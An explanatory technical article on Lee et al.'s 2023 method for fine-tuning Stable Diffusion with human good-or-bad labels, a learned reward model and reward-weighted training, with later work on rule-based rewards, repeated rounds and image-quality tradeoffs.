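# Reward-weighted fine-tuning of text-to-image models from human feedback (Lee et al. 2023)

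## Background: text-to-image models and learning from human judgments

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark whether images from Stable Diffusion v1.5 matched the written prompts used to generate them. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those marks for other images. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own images, weighting each by its predicted reward so that the model imitated its better-matching outputs more strongly.

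Lee et al., a team of nine at Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley, released the work in February 2023. Most parts of the method came from earlier work. The overall plan came from language models, the update rule came from robotics, and the reward model builds on CLIP, an existing image-and-text network. The team aimed to improve text-image alignment, meaning how well an image shows what its prompt asks for (not "AI alignment" in the wider sense). This is separate from image fidelity, meaning how good and natural an image looks regardless of its prompt, and a method can improve one while worsening the other.

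### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: a generator that turns random noise into an image by removing noise in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the method the form that most later work builds on. Training starts by ruining good images. A fixed procedure adds a little Gaussian noise to a training image $x_0$, then a little more, for $T$ steps (Ho and colleagues used 1,000), until only noise remains. There is no need to run the steps one at a time, because a single formula gives the noisy image at any step $t$:

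$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last.

A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ then receives the noisy image, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, an encoding of the caption $c$. Its task is to predict the noise. The denoising loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise:

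$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Generation runs in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, the sampler uses the network to estimate the noise from the current image and the prompt, subtracts a scaled part of that estimate, and adds a small amount of fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single large step would produce a blur. Given a very noisy image, even a perfect network can only predict the average of all the clean images that might lie underneath. With small steps, the image takes shape gradually. The early steps set its overall structure, presumably including the number of dogs, and the later ones add detail.

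Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed version of the image instead of the pixels. In their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) credit this design with making text-to-image models practical.

### Why the loss only bounds the likelihood

The usual way to make a generative model imitate data is to raise its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each example. A diffusion model does assign a probability to every image, but nobody can compute it exactly. The model could have reached $x_0$ along any of an enormous number of noisy paths, and the probability of the image is an integral over all of them:

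$$p_\theta(x_0) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

The way round this is to look only at paths that the noising procedure, written $q$, would produce from $x_0$. Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) then gives

$$-\log p_\theta(x_0) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q\left[-\log \frac{p_\theta(x_0, \dots, x_T)}{q(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid x_0)}\right]$$

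The right-hand side splits into one term per step. Each term except the first and last compares two Gaussian distributions and reduces to the squared error in predicting the noise, multiplied by a weight that depends on $t$. Lowering this weighted error therefore raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, though the gap between the bound and the true value remains unknown.

The commonly used denoising loss is one step further from the likelihood than the bound is, because Ho and colleagues dropped the bound's weights to get better images. They measured image quality with FID, the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, training on the true bound gave an FID of 13.51, and training on the unweighted loss gave 3.17. The unweighted loss made the likelihood bound slightly worse, at 3.75 bits per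 dimension instead of 3.70, but the field chose image quality over likelihood. So where Lee and colleagues write a log-likelihood in their objective, training actually lowers a denoising loss that stands in for it.

### CLIP and the CLIP score

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is used here both to turn the generator's prompt into numbers and to compare images with text so that results can be graded automatically. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between every image and every text. Training increases the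 similarity of the $N$ true pairs and decreases that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. Afterwards, a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have vectors that point in similar directions.

Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption and found it very inefficient because the text people write next to pictures varies so much. Matching whole captions to images was much more efficient, but it is probably also a less demanding task. To pick the right caption out of a batch of 32,768, the size they used, the network will usually only need to detect that the picture contains dogs, and their number will seldom matter. The captions also provide little information about quantity. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) notes that for larger numbers people tend to write "many" or "a group of" instead of counting. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) tested a variety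 of CLIP models and concluded that they do not handle quantity well, though it used hand-built datasets, which are simpler than real photographs.

This matters for Stable Diffusion v1.5 because it uses CLIP's text encoder. Lee and colleagues left that encoder frozen and fine-tuned only the diffusion part, so the rest of the model cannot use any difference between "four dogs" and "five dogs" that the encoder fails to capture.

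The CLIP score turns the similarity into a grade. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined it for a caption vector $c$ and an image vector $v$ as

$$\text{CLIP-S}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

Cosines in practice ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 only stretches the score over most of the range from 0 to 1. The score was meant to judge machine-written captions without any human-written caption for comparison, and it did this well. On a set of 17,000 expert ratings, its rank correlation with the raters was 0.512, against 0.501 for the best earlier metric, which used several human captions. When the researchers paired a true caption with one in which a single noun was wrong (such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle"), the true caption scored higher 87 percent of the time.

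Those tests concern captions, mostly literal ones. Researchers who build image generators instead hold the prompt fixed and use the score to grade the images. Lee and colleagues objected that such scores are not calibrated to human intent, and the complaint is still current. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to CLIP-style training, which teaches a model to rank matches but not to place them on an absolute scale. As a result, scores fall within a narrow band and fail to reflect partial mismatches in long texts. The prompts in the 2023 work were short, but a picture of three dogs for the prompt "two dogs" is also a partial mismatch, and early-2023 generators kept producing images with errors of this kind.

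### What the models of early 2023 got wrong

Lee and colleagues list two known weaknesses of text-to-image models at the time. The models could not reliably write legible text inside an image, and they struggled with prompts that combine several objects or properties. The researchers chose to study errors that a rater can check at a glance, in the number of objects, their color, the background, and combinations of these, such as "two green dogs on the table". A typical bad image for that prompt showed dogs on a table but in the wrong color, or green dogs but one too many.

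Labelers accepted about 70 percent of Stable Diffusion's images for color prompts, but only about a third for prompts that specified a number of objects and barely more for combined prompts. Color alone was a fairly mild problem. Counting may explain much of the poor result on combined prompts, since the paper's examples of these also ask for a number of objects.

The denoising loss averages the error in predicted noise over the whole image and has no term for whether the finished image matches the prompt. More training on captioned images might help indirectly, but a direct remedy needs a signal about whether the image matches the prompt. People can provide that signal quickly, since counting the dogs in a picture takes only a second or two.

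### The recipe from language models

Developers of language models already had a method for outputs that are easy to judge and hard to specify, and Liu and colleagues trace ChatGPT to it. It has three stages. People first judge outputs of the model, most often by choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. Those judgments then train a reward model $r_\phi(c, x)$, which maps a prompt $c$ and an output $x$ to a single number. For pairwise choices the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring $x^w$ to $x^l$ depends only on the difference of their rewards:

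$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. (Lee and colleagues asked for a plain good-or-bad mark on each image, so their reward model needs no such assumption.)

In the last stage the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

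$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x \sim p_\theta(x \mid c)}\big[\,r_\phi(c, x)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x \mid c)\,\Vert\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\big)\big]$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from the original one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \Vert q)$ is the average of $\log(p(x)/q(x))$ over samples from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the fine-tuned model starts to favor outputs that the original would hardly ever have produced. The constant $\beta$ sets the price.

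The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It is trained on judgments of a limited set of outputs, and its scores can be badly wrong on outputs far from that set. Optimizing hard for the score will favor outputs that the reward model overrates. The measured reward then rises while the outputs get worse by the standard the reward was meant to capture, which is called reward overoptimization. Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty can also limit improvement by holding the fine-tuned model too close to its starting point.

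Lee and colleagues kept the first two stages and changed the third. They thought reinforcement learning might well produce better models, since it trains on fresh samples and includes the KL penalty, but they put it off because it usually takes extensive tuning and engineering effort. That was a fair description of the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Liu and colleagues call "notoriously difficult to tune". Diffusion models add another obstacle, because many reinforcement learning algorithms need the probability that the model assigned to its output, and for a finished diffusion image that probability is the integral that nobody can compute. DDPO, a method from later in 2023, avoids the integral by treating each denoising step as a separate decision.

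### Weighted imitation

Lee et al. instead used a method with roots in robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted a robot arm to learn which motor commands move its hand along a desired path. An arm with more joints than the task requires can make the same hand movement in infinitely many ways, some much more wasteful than others. Gradient-based reinforcement learning was too slow for this, and random search could produce commands unsuitable for a physical robot.

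Their solution lets the arm act with some random variation and records each situation, command and reward. It then fits the controller to the recorded commands by regression, weighting each command according to its reward, and repeats the cycle with the improved controller. The weights must be positive, so the method first transforms the rewards with an exponential function. Peters and Schaal derived the procedure by generalizing a 1997 framework of Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. In simulation, an arm with three degrees of freedom learned to trace a figure eight in about two hours, using commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones. An arm with seven degrees of freedom took about six hours and tracked its path almost as accurately, though its commands were further from the optimum.

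For image generation, read "prompt" for the situation and "image" for the command. The model generates images, the reward model scores them, and the model then trains on them with its ordinary loss, weighted by reward. There is no new algorithm to tune. There is also a closer link to the KL-penalized objective than the difference in machinery suggests. The distribution that maximizes that objective is

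$$p^*(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r_\phi(c, x)/\beta\big)$$

which is the original model's distribution tilted toward high reward. Anyone who samples from the original model, weights each sample by $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$ and imitates the result is aiming at the same target, and with unlimited samples and an exact log-likelihood would hit it.

Diffusion models do not provide an exact log-likelihood, so *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black et al. 2023), which introduced DDPO, calls reward-weighted regression on a diffusion model "not theoretically justified" and says it optimizes the reward only very approximately. The number of sampled images is also limited, which may hurt more on hard prompts. If none of the images generated for "five dogs" contains five dogs, reweighting them cannot add a correct example.

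How much that limit matters depends on where the samples come from. Offline fine-tuning trains the model on a fixed set of samples collected beforehand, so a model that gets better at counting never trains on its own improved pictures. Online fine-tuning draws and scores new samples from the model as it changes. Lee and colleagues worked offline, with images from the unmodified Stable Diffusion, so Black and colleagues class their method as a single round of reward-weighted regression. Further rounds of sampling and training would make it an online method.

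## The human labels and the reward model

### Prompts and labels

Lee and colleagues built 2,774 prompts from nine colors, the numbers one to six, eight backgrounds (including a forest, the moon and San Francisco) and 25 objects (such as dogs, cakes and airplanes). Each prompt combines an object with a color, a number, a background or some mix of these, as in "a dog on the moon" or "two blue dogs in the forest". Stable Diffusion made 60 images for some prompts and 6 for others, depending on the category, for a total of 27,528. Most prompts must have had only six, since 60 images each would have covered only about 460 prompts.

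Two people labeled the images for training. They saw three at a time, all from the same prompt, and marked each one good if it matched the prompt and bad if it did not. They could skip hard cases, which the team left out of the training.

| Category | Images | Good | Bad | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6,480 | 34.4% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| Color | 3,480 | 70.4% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
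| Combination | 15,168 | 35.8% | 59.9% | 4.3% |

The paper also gives an overall figure of 46.5 percent good, but these rows average about 42.6 percent when weighted by size, so the rows are the better guide.

The result for count prompts is worse than it sounds, because they include easy ones such as "one dog". The labelers passed 35.8 percent of the images for combined prompts, which is a little more than the other rows would suggest is possible. An image for "two blue dogs in the forest" has to get the number, the color and the background right. If each kind of error were as common as in the other rows, at most 34.4 percent of the images could pass, and only about 16 percent would if the errors were independent. Perhaps some combined prompts left out the number or asked for a small one.

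The team chose good-or-bad labels because the prompts were simple and the criteria fairly clear. They expected rankings to be more useful for complex or subjective prompts, such as requests for a work of art. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) later supported this view in *Pref-GRPO*, arguing that when two images are close in quality, deciding which is better is usually more reliable than giving each a well-calibrated score. For a question such as whether a picture contains two dogs, though, a yes or no captures most of the answer.

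A binary label loses some information. For the prompt "two dogs", a picture of three dogs and a picture of six are both labeled "bad". The labels also contain almost no information about image fidelity, since the labelers mainly judged whether images matched the prompt. Lee and colleagues suspected that some of the oversaturated colors in the fine-tuned model's output came from similar images that had scored well in the training set. They suggested that future raters also look for faults such as unrealistic anatomy.

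Lee and colleagues don't report how often their two labelers agreed, so it is hard to know how noisy the labels are. A year later, Kimin Lee's group built a similar dataset, described in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024). They kept the good-or-bad label but used three annotators per image and took the majority view. The dataset covers 27,500 images from the newer Stable Diffusion v2.1. Its count prompts also range from one to six objects, and 43 percent of the images for those prompts were marked good.

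### From labels to a score

The reward model has to score any image against any prompt, including unlabeled pairs. It takes the image and prompt vectors from the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, joins them end to end and passes them through a small two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units per layer. A sigmoid function then maps the output to a score between 0 and 1.

The small network can learn from the labels which parts of the CLIP vectors matter for colors, numbers and backgrounds, whereas the CLIP score applies a fixed formula to them. But the network cannot recover information that CLIP left out of the vectors. Stable Diffusion v1.5 also encodes its prompts with CLIP, so the image generator and the reward model may well share weaknesses, for instance with numbers.

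Training uses about 23,000 of the labeled images and keeps the rest for validation. With $y = 1$ for a good image and $y = 0$ for a bad one, the main loss is the squared error

$$L_{\text{MSE}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,c,\,y)}\left[\big(y - r_\phi(c, x)\big)^2\right]$$

The score that minimizes this loss for any group of similar cases is the average of their labels. A reward of 0.7 therefore means, roughly, that a labeler would mark such an image good 70 percent of the time.

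A reward model could reduce its error quite a lot by scoring the prompt and ignoring the image, because most images for count prompts are bad and most images for color prompts are good. The labeled data also never pair a good image with a wrong prompt. Lee and colleagues added a second loss that supplies such pairs without more human labeling.

### Prompt classification

For an image labeled good, the team generated altered versions of its prompt by rule, turning "red dog" into "blue dog" or "green dog". The reward model scores the image against all $N$ prompts, the true one included, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

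$$P_\phi(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r_\phi(c_i, x)/T\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(r_\phi(c_j, x)/T\big)}$$

The extra loss $L_{\text{pc}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability for the true prompt, averaged over images. It is small when the true prompt scores well above the altered ones, which a network that ignores either the picture or the prompt cannot achieve. The full training loss is

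$$L_{\text{reward}}(\phi) = L_{\text{MSE}}(\phi) + \lambda\, L_{\text{pc}}(\phi)$$

with the temperature $T$ set to 2 and the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5. The paper does not give a value for $N$.

Suppose that an image gets a reward of 0.9 with its true prompt and 0.1 with each of four altered ones. The probability for the true prompt is then

$$\frac{e^{0.9/2}}{e^{0.9/2} + 4\,e^{0.1/2}} \approx 0.27$$

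Chance would give the true prompt a probability of 0.20. Even perfect rewards, 1 for the true prompt and 0 for the others, would raise this only to about 0.29, because the sigmoid limits how far apart the rewards can be and the temperature halves the gap. The extra loss therefore has a small effect, but one that hardly weakens as the reward model improves. In this example, the slope of the extra loss with respect to the true prompt's reward, multiplied by the weight $\lambda$, keeps a magnitude close to 0.2. The slope of the squared error on a good image, by contrast, shrinks from 1.8 when the reward is 0.1 to 0.2 when it is 0.9. The labels therefore dominate while the reward model is badly wrong, and the extra loss has relatively more influence once the model is nearly right.

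Lee and colleagues say they apply this loss only to images labeled good. This makes sense because if an image for "two dogs" shows three, treating "two dogs" as the right answer and "three dogs" as a wrong one would contradict the labeler. Their pseudocode has no such filter and applies the loss to every image. The pseudocode is plainly a sketch (it uses one variable both to count the altered prompts and to hold the number word), so the text more likely describes what they ran.

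Another mismatch, between the example in the paper's text and its pseudocode, could matter more. The example changes only the color, but the pseudocode draws a new number, color, object and background at random, so nearly every altered prompt would name a different object. CLIP's vectors easily separate dogs from cakes, so a reward model could pick out the true prompt without using the color or number.

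Kim and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of altered prompts matters. Their method, TextNorm, applies the same softmax when scoring an image instead of during training, so a reward counts for less if the image scores nearly as high with altered prompts. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random good image outscores a random bad one, where 0.5 is guessing. PickScore, a reward model trained on a large set of human preferences, had an AUROC of 0.764 on its own. Normalizing over altered prompts that a language model wrote to stay close to the original raised this to 0.780, while normalizing over random prompts lowered it to 0.641. Because this result is about scoring rather than training, it does not show that random prompts would have hurt the 2023 reward model, though the model would probably have learned less about counting from them.

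### How well the reward model predicts people

Lee and colleagues tested the reward model on pairs of new images, each pair from a single prompt, by checking whether it gave the higher score to the image that a human rater preferred. On unseen prompts it did so about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was more accurate than the CLIP score on both seen and unseen prompts. A version without prompt classification was less accurate than the full model on both.

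"Unseen" here means only that the team held five objects (bear, tiger, rabbit, rose and wolf) out of the training labels. The colors, numbers and backgrounds in the test were familiar, and CLIP's own training data surely included tigers. The result shows that the reward model can apply what it learned about dogs to tigers, but not that it can handle a new kind of request, such as "a dog to the left of a cat".

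An accuracy of 80 percent also means that one pair in five is in the wrong order. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among people. In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) had several annotators judge the same generated images, and pairs of annotators agreed 88 percent of the time. The annotators judged single images rather than pairs of images, so 88 percent is not a strict ceiling, but it suggests that a perfect score was not possible.

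When Lee and colleagues halved the number of images per prompt, accuracy fell on both seen and unseen prompts. They concluded that both the amount and the diversity of human data matter. The result seems to support only the claim about amount, since the experiment removed images but kept the same prompts. A test with half as many objects or colors would have been better evidence about diversity.

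Counting was also hard for later reward models trained on far more human judgments than Lee et al. collected. On the count prompts of Kim and colleagues, ImageReward had an AUROC of 0.657 and PickScore 0.731, compared with 0.595 for CLIP.

### Rules instead of labels

Questions of count and color have definite answers, so a program can check them if it can find the objects. Ghosh and colleagues built GenEval to do this. An object detector trained on photographs draws a box around each object in an image. For a count prompt, the program checks that the number of boxes equals the number requested. For a color prompt, it crops the image to the box, paints the background gray and uses CLIP to choose the best-fitting color word. The detector tended to report too many objects when several were present, so the team raised its confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 for counting.

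GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83 percent of images. On counting, its agreement with them was 22 percentage points higher than that of the CLIP score. It gave Stable Diffusion v1.5 a score of 35 percent for counting and 76 percent for color, close to the 34.4 and 70.4 percent from Lee et al.'s labelers. (The match on counting is partly luck, because GenEval asks only for two, three or four objects.)

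Ghosh and colleagues meant GenEval as a benchmark, but other researchers now use its rules as a training reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, score a count prompt as

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{generated}} - N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}$$

For color, an image gets part of the reward if the number of objects is right and the rest if the color is right too. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (Wang and Yu, 2025) uses the same rules. The rules need no human labels, and the count rule gives partial credit, unlike a good-or-bad label. A picture of four dogs for the prompt "five dogs" gets 0.8, so a generator can still learn from the reward even if it never produces five dogs.

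These rules don't measure how the image looks. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on them with and without a KL penalty. Both versions reached a GenEval score of 0.95, but an automatic rating of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) addresses this problem by combining the rule's score with the image's similarity to a reference picture.

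The rules also cover only what the detector can find. Ghosh and colleagues note that GenEval can count people but not the fingers on their hands, and that it makes mistakes on overlapping objects and clip art. Wang and colleagues note that it does not test style, actions or logical reasoning, among other things.

Even on count and color, the rules have become less reliable as generators have improved. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected over 23,000 human judgments of images from eight generators. GenEval's score for Stable Diffusion v2.1 was within about two points of the human score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval's score was 75.4 percent correct and the human score was 93.1 percent. *EPIC* (2026) describes a similar check, in which GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. A rule with errors like these, used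 as a training reward, penalizes correct images and presumably favors plain scenes with well-separated objects, which are easier for the detector.

Some newer training methods replace the detector with a vision-language model that answers a checklist of questions about each image. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses Qwen3.6-27B for this. The model also checks for known ways of gaming the reward, such as unrequested garbled text. It compares each image with one that the original generator made from the same prompt to catch a drift toward photorealism.

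## The reward-weighted update and its cost in image quality

With a reward model that can score any image, Lee et al. could turn to the image generator itself. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it by minimizing

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{model}}}\big[-r_\phi(c,x)\,\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the model's own images, with each image's loss multiplied by its reward, so an image with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a reward of 0.1. In practice, the denoising loss replaces the log-likelihood.

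The second term is the ordinary training loss on captioned web images like those Stable Diffusion was first trained on. The constant $\beta$ sets its weight, and the paper does not give its value. This term has a similar purpose to a KL penalty, but it pulls the model toward real captioned images instead of toward the original model's output.

The model's own images were the 23,000 labeled ones used to train the reward model and 16,000 unlabeled ones. The web images were 625,000 from LAION-5B, a large public collection, chosen because an automatic predictor rated them as attractive. The text encoder stayed frozen, so only the diffusion part changed. Training ran for 10,000 updates on four GPUs, and each update used 256 of the model's own images and 256 from LAION. Training therefore passed through the model's own images about 66 times and the LAION images about four times. That much repetition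 risks overfitting, and Lee and colleagues added the second term to reduce that risk.

### What one round can do

Multiplying an image's loss by its reward has the same effect as changing how often the image appears in the training set. A model that learned the reweighted set perfectly would have the distribution

$$p_{\text{new}}(x\mid c) = \frac{r_\phi(c,x)\;p_{\text{old}}(x\mid c)}{Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[r_\phi(c,x)\big]$$

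Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove this for flow matching in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, and its network predicts a velocity that carries noise toward an image. Their proof uses a squared-error loss and needs no likelihood. The same reasoning applies to the denoising loss, so Black and colleagues' objection that this loss is only a stand-in for the likelihood matters less in the ideal case. The objection still matters in real training, where the network's capacity and the number of samples are limited.

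The reward approximates the probability that a labeler would mark the image good, so by Bayes' rule $p_{\text{new}}$ is the distribution of the old model's images that a labeler would accept.

As an illustration, take the count prompts, for which labelers marked 36 percent of the images good (leaving out the skipped ones). Suppose that every good image gets a reward of 0.9 and every bad one 0.1. After one ideal round, the share of good images is

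$$\frac{0.36\times 0.9}{0.36\times 0.9 + 0.64\times 0.1} \approx 0.84$$

Each round multiplies the odds of a good image by nine, so a second round, using fresh samples from the improved model, would raise the probability to about 0.98.

Because the reward is always above zero, the model lowers its loss by imitating any training image, even one with six dogs for the prompt "two dogs". Such images become rarer in its output only because good ones outweigh them in training. *SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the lack of a signal to "unfit" bad samples as one of two reasons why repeated reward-weighted training fails in practice. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) also argues that negative feedback is crucial, especially for diffusion models. About 60 percent of Lee et al.'s labels on count prompts were "bad", and the update used them only to reduce the weights on images.

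Reweighting also has no effect on a prompt such as "five dogs" if all its images are wrong and get the same reward, because the reward then cancels in the formula. The model can improve on that prompt only through what it learns from other prompts, such as "five cats", or from the LAION images. All prompts also share one network, in which the easy ones carry more weight. With the rewards from the illustration, the average image for a color prompt would have a weight of about 0.72, against 0.39 for a count prompt, although the model most needed help with counting.

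### What many rounds do

The paper describes its three stages as steps to repeat, but the experiments ran them once. Fan and colleagues worked out what happens if the model keeps generating new images and training on them. With a weight $w(x)$ and perfect learning in each round, the distribution after $N$ rounds is

$$p_N(x) \;\propto\; w(x)^N\, p_{\text{old}}(x)$$

As the number of rounds $N$ grows, all the probability moves to the single image with the highest reward. If two images with rewards of 0.95 and 0.90 start out almost equally likely, the first is about 15 times as likely as the second after 50 rounds. If both show two dogs for the prompt "two dogs", the gap in their scores is probably noise in the reward model, and the extra rounds have amplified it.

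If the weight is $\exp(\tau r)$, then $N$ rounds weight the original model's distribution by $\exp(N\tau r)$, which gives the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective with a penalty constant of $1/(N\tau)$. Each further round is therefore equivalent to lowering the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Fan and colleagues address this by adding a penalty on the squared difference between the predictions of the fine-tuned network and those of the original. They prove that this squared difference, averaged over the generation process and multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two models' output distributions. That squared distance is the smallest average squared distance that images from one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. They chose the Wasserstein distance because the KL divergence takes a lot of computation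 for flow models.

In one test, Stable Diffusion 3 was fine-tuned on the prompt "a cat in the sky", with CLIP similarity as the reward. Diversity, measured as the average distance between the CLIP vectors of the generated images, was 4.78 for the original model, 3.47 after training without the penalty, and 4.21 with it. The model trained with the penalty also got a higher reward than the one trained without it (35.46 against 33.63). The test was small, with averages over 64 samples, but the penalty also raised diversity for two other training methods.

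Liao and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to maximize PickScore. The model collapsed under positive weights, with or without a drift penalty. Training was stable when they gave below-average images negative weights and kept the penalty. A difference between the penalties may explain why these results conflict with those of Fan and colleagues, who tie the model to the fixed original. Liao and colleagues tie it to a moving average of its own recent versions, which slows its drift but doesn't limit how far it can move from the original.

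Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that a KL penalty can't bring back a kind of image the model has stopped producing, because training estimates the penalty from images the current model generates. The pre-training term in the 2023 loss avoids this problem because the LAION images stay the same whatever the model generates, but it protects only the kinds of image that LAION contains.

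### What the raters preferred

Lee et al. tested the fine-tuned model on 120 prompts, half of which used the five objects that were missing from the human labels. For each prompt, nine raters saw two anonymous sets of four images, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the original. They chose the better set or declared a tie, judging text-image alignment and fidelity separately.

The fine-tuned model won at least seven of the nine votes on alignment for 50 percent of the prompts. Lee and colleagues call this a "two-thirds vote", but seven of nine is 78 percent. The original model won at least seven votes on fidelity for 15 percent of the prompts and the fine-tuned model for 10 percent. Neither model reached seven votes for the other 75 percent.

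The paper's headline figure is an improvement in alignment of "up to 47%", which it does not explain. This is probably the 50 percent of comparisons that the fine-tuned model clearly won minus the roughly 3 percent that the original clearly won, since the paper calculates another gain in the same way. The figure does not mean that the share of correct images rose by 47 percent.

Lee and colleagues also report the average share of votes, where the remainder are ties:

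| Prompts | Alignment: tuned better | Alignment: original better | Fidelity: tuned better | Fidelity: original better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, color | 58.9% | 10.0% | 53.9% | 28.3% |
| Seen, count | 69.4% | 11.7% | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| Seen, background | 53.3% | 14.4% | 43.9% | 39.4% |
| Unseen, color | 57.2% | 14.4% | 39.4% | 38.9% |
| Unseen, count | 69.4% | 8.3% | 42.8% | 36.7% |
| Unseen, background | 55.6% | 11.1% | 46.1% | 35.6% |

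The alignment gain is largest for counting, where the original model was weakest. The gain is about as large for unseen objects, such as tigers, as for seen ones, which suggests that the model learned something about numbers and colors in general. However, the paper does not list the prompts behind the 16,000 unlabeled images, so the model may have trained on some pictures of tigers that only the reward model had scored.

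The average fidelity vote favors the fine-tuned model in every row, which seems to contradict the 15 to 10 percent result. Both can be true if the fine-tuned images usually looked slightly better but looked plainly worse on some prompts. Raters may also have given a set of images credit for quality because it matched the prompt. The averages are weak evidence, because the paper reports spreads of 25 to 39 percentage points around the fine-tuned model's fidelity shares, and most of the gaps are under 11 points. The votes on these prompts do not establish much of a loss in fidelity.

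### What happened to image fidelity elsewhere

The loss in image quality is clearer on ordinary captions. Lee et al. generated an image for each of 40,504 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and computed the FID between the generated images and the real photographs. FID compares the means and covariances of vectors that an image-recognition network computes from the two sets of images, so it gets worse if the generated images look unnatural or vary too little. They also measured the average reward on the 120 test prompts.

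| Model | FID (lower is better) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on labeled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| With unlabeled images added | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| With LAION images added as well | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Training on the labeled images alone nearly doubled the FID. Adding the 16,000 unlabeled images improved both the FID and the reward, and required no further human effort. Adding the LAION images then improved the FID without lowering the reward. Together, the two additions reversed nearly four fifths of the increase in FID, but it remained somewhat higher than the original model's.

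The scores in the reward column come from the same reward model that training used, so the rise from 0.43 to 0.79 could include images that the model overrates. The size of the rise is at least plausible for one round. With the rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 from the earlier illustration, an average of 0.43 would also rise to 0.79, though the exact match is a coincidence because those two rewards were arbitrary. The raters' votes are better evidence that alignment improved, but the team collected them only for the final model, so nobody knows whether people would also have found that using the LAION images didn't reduce alignment.

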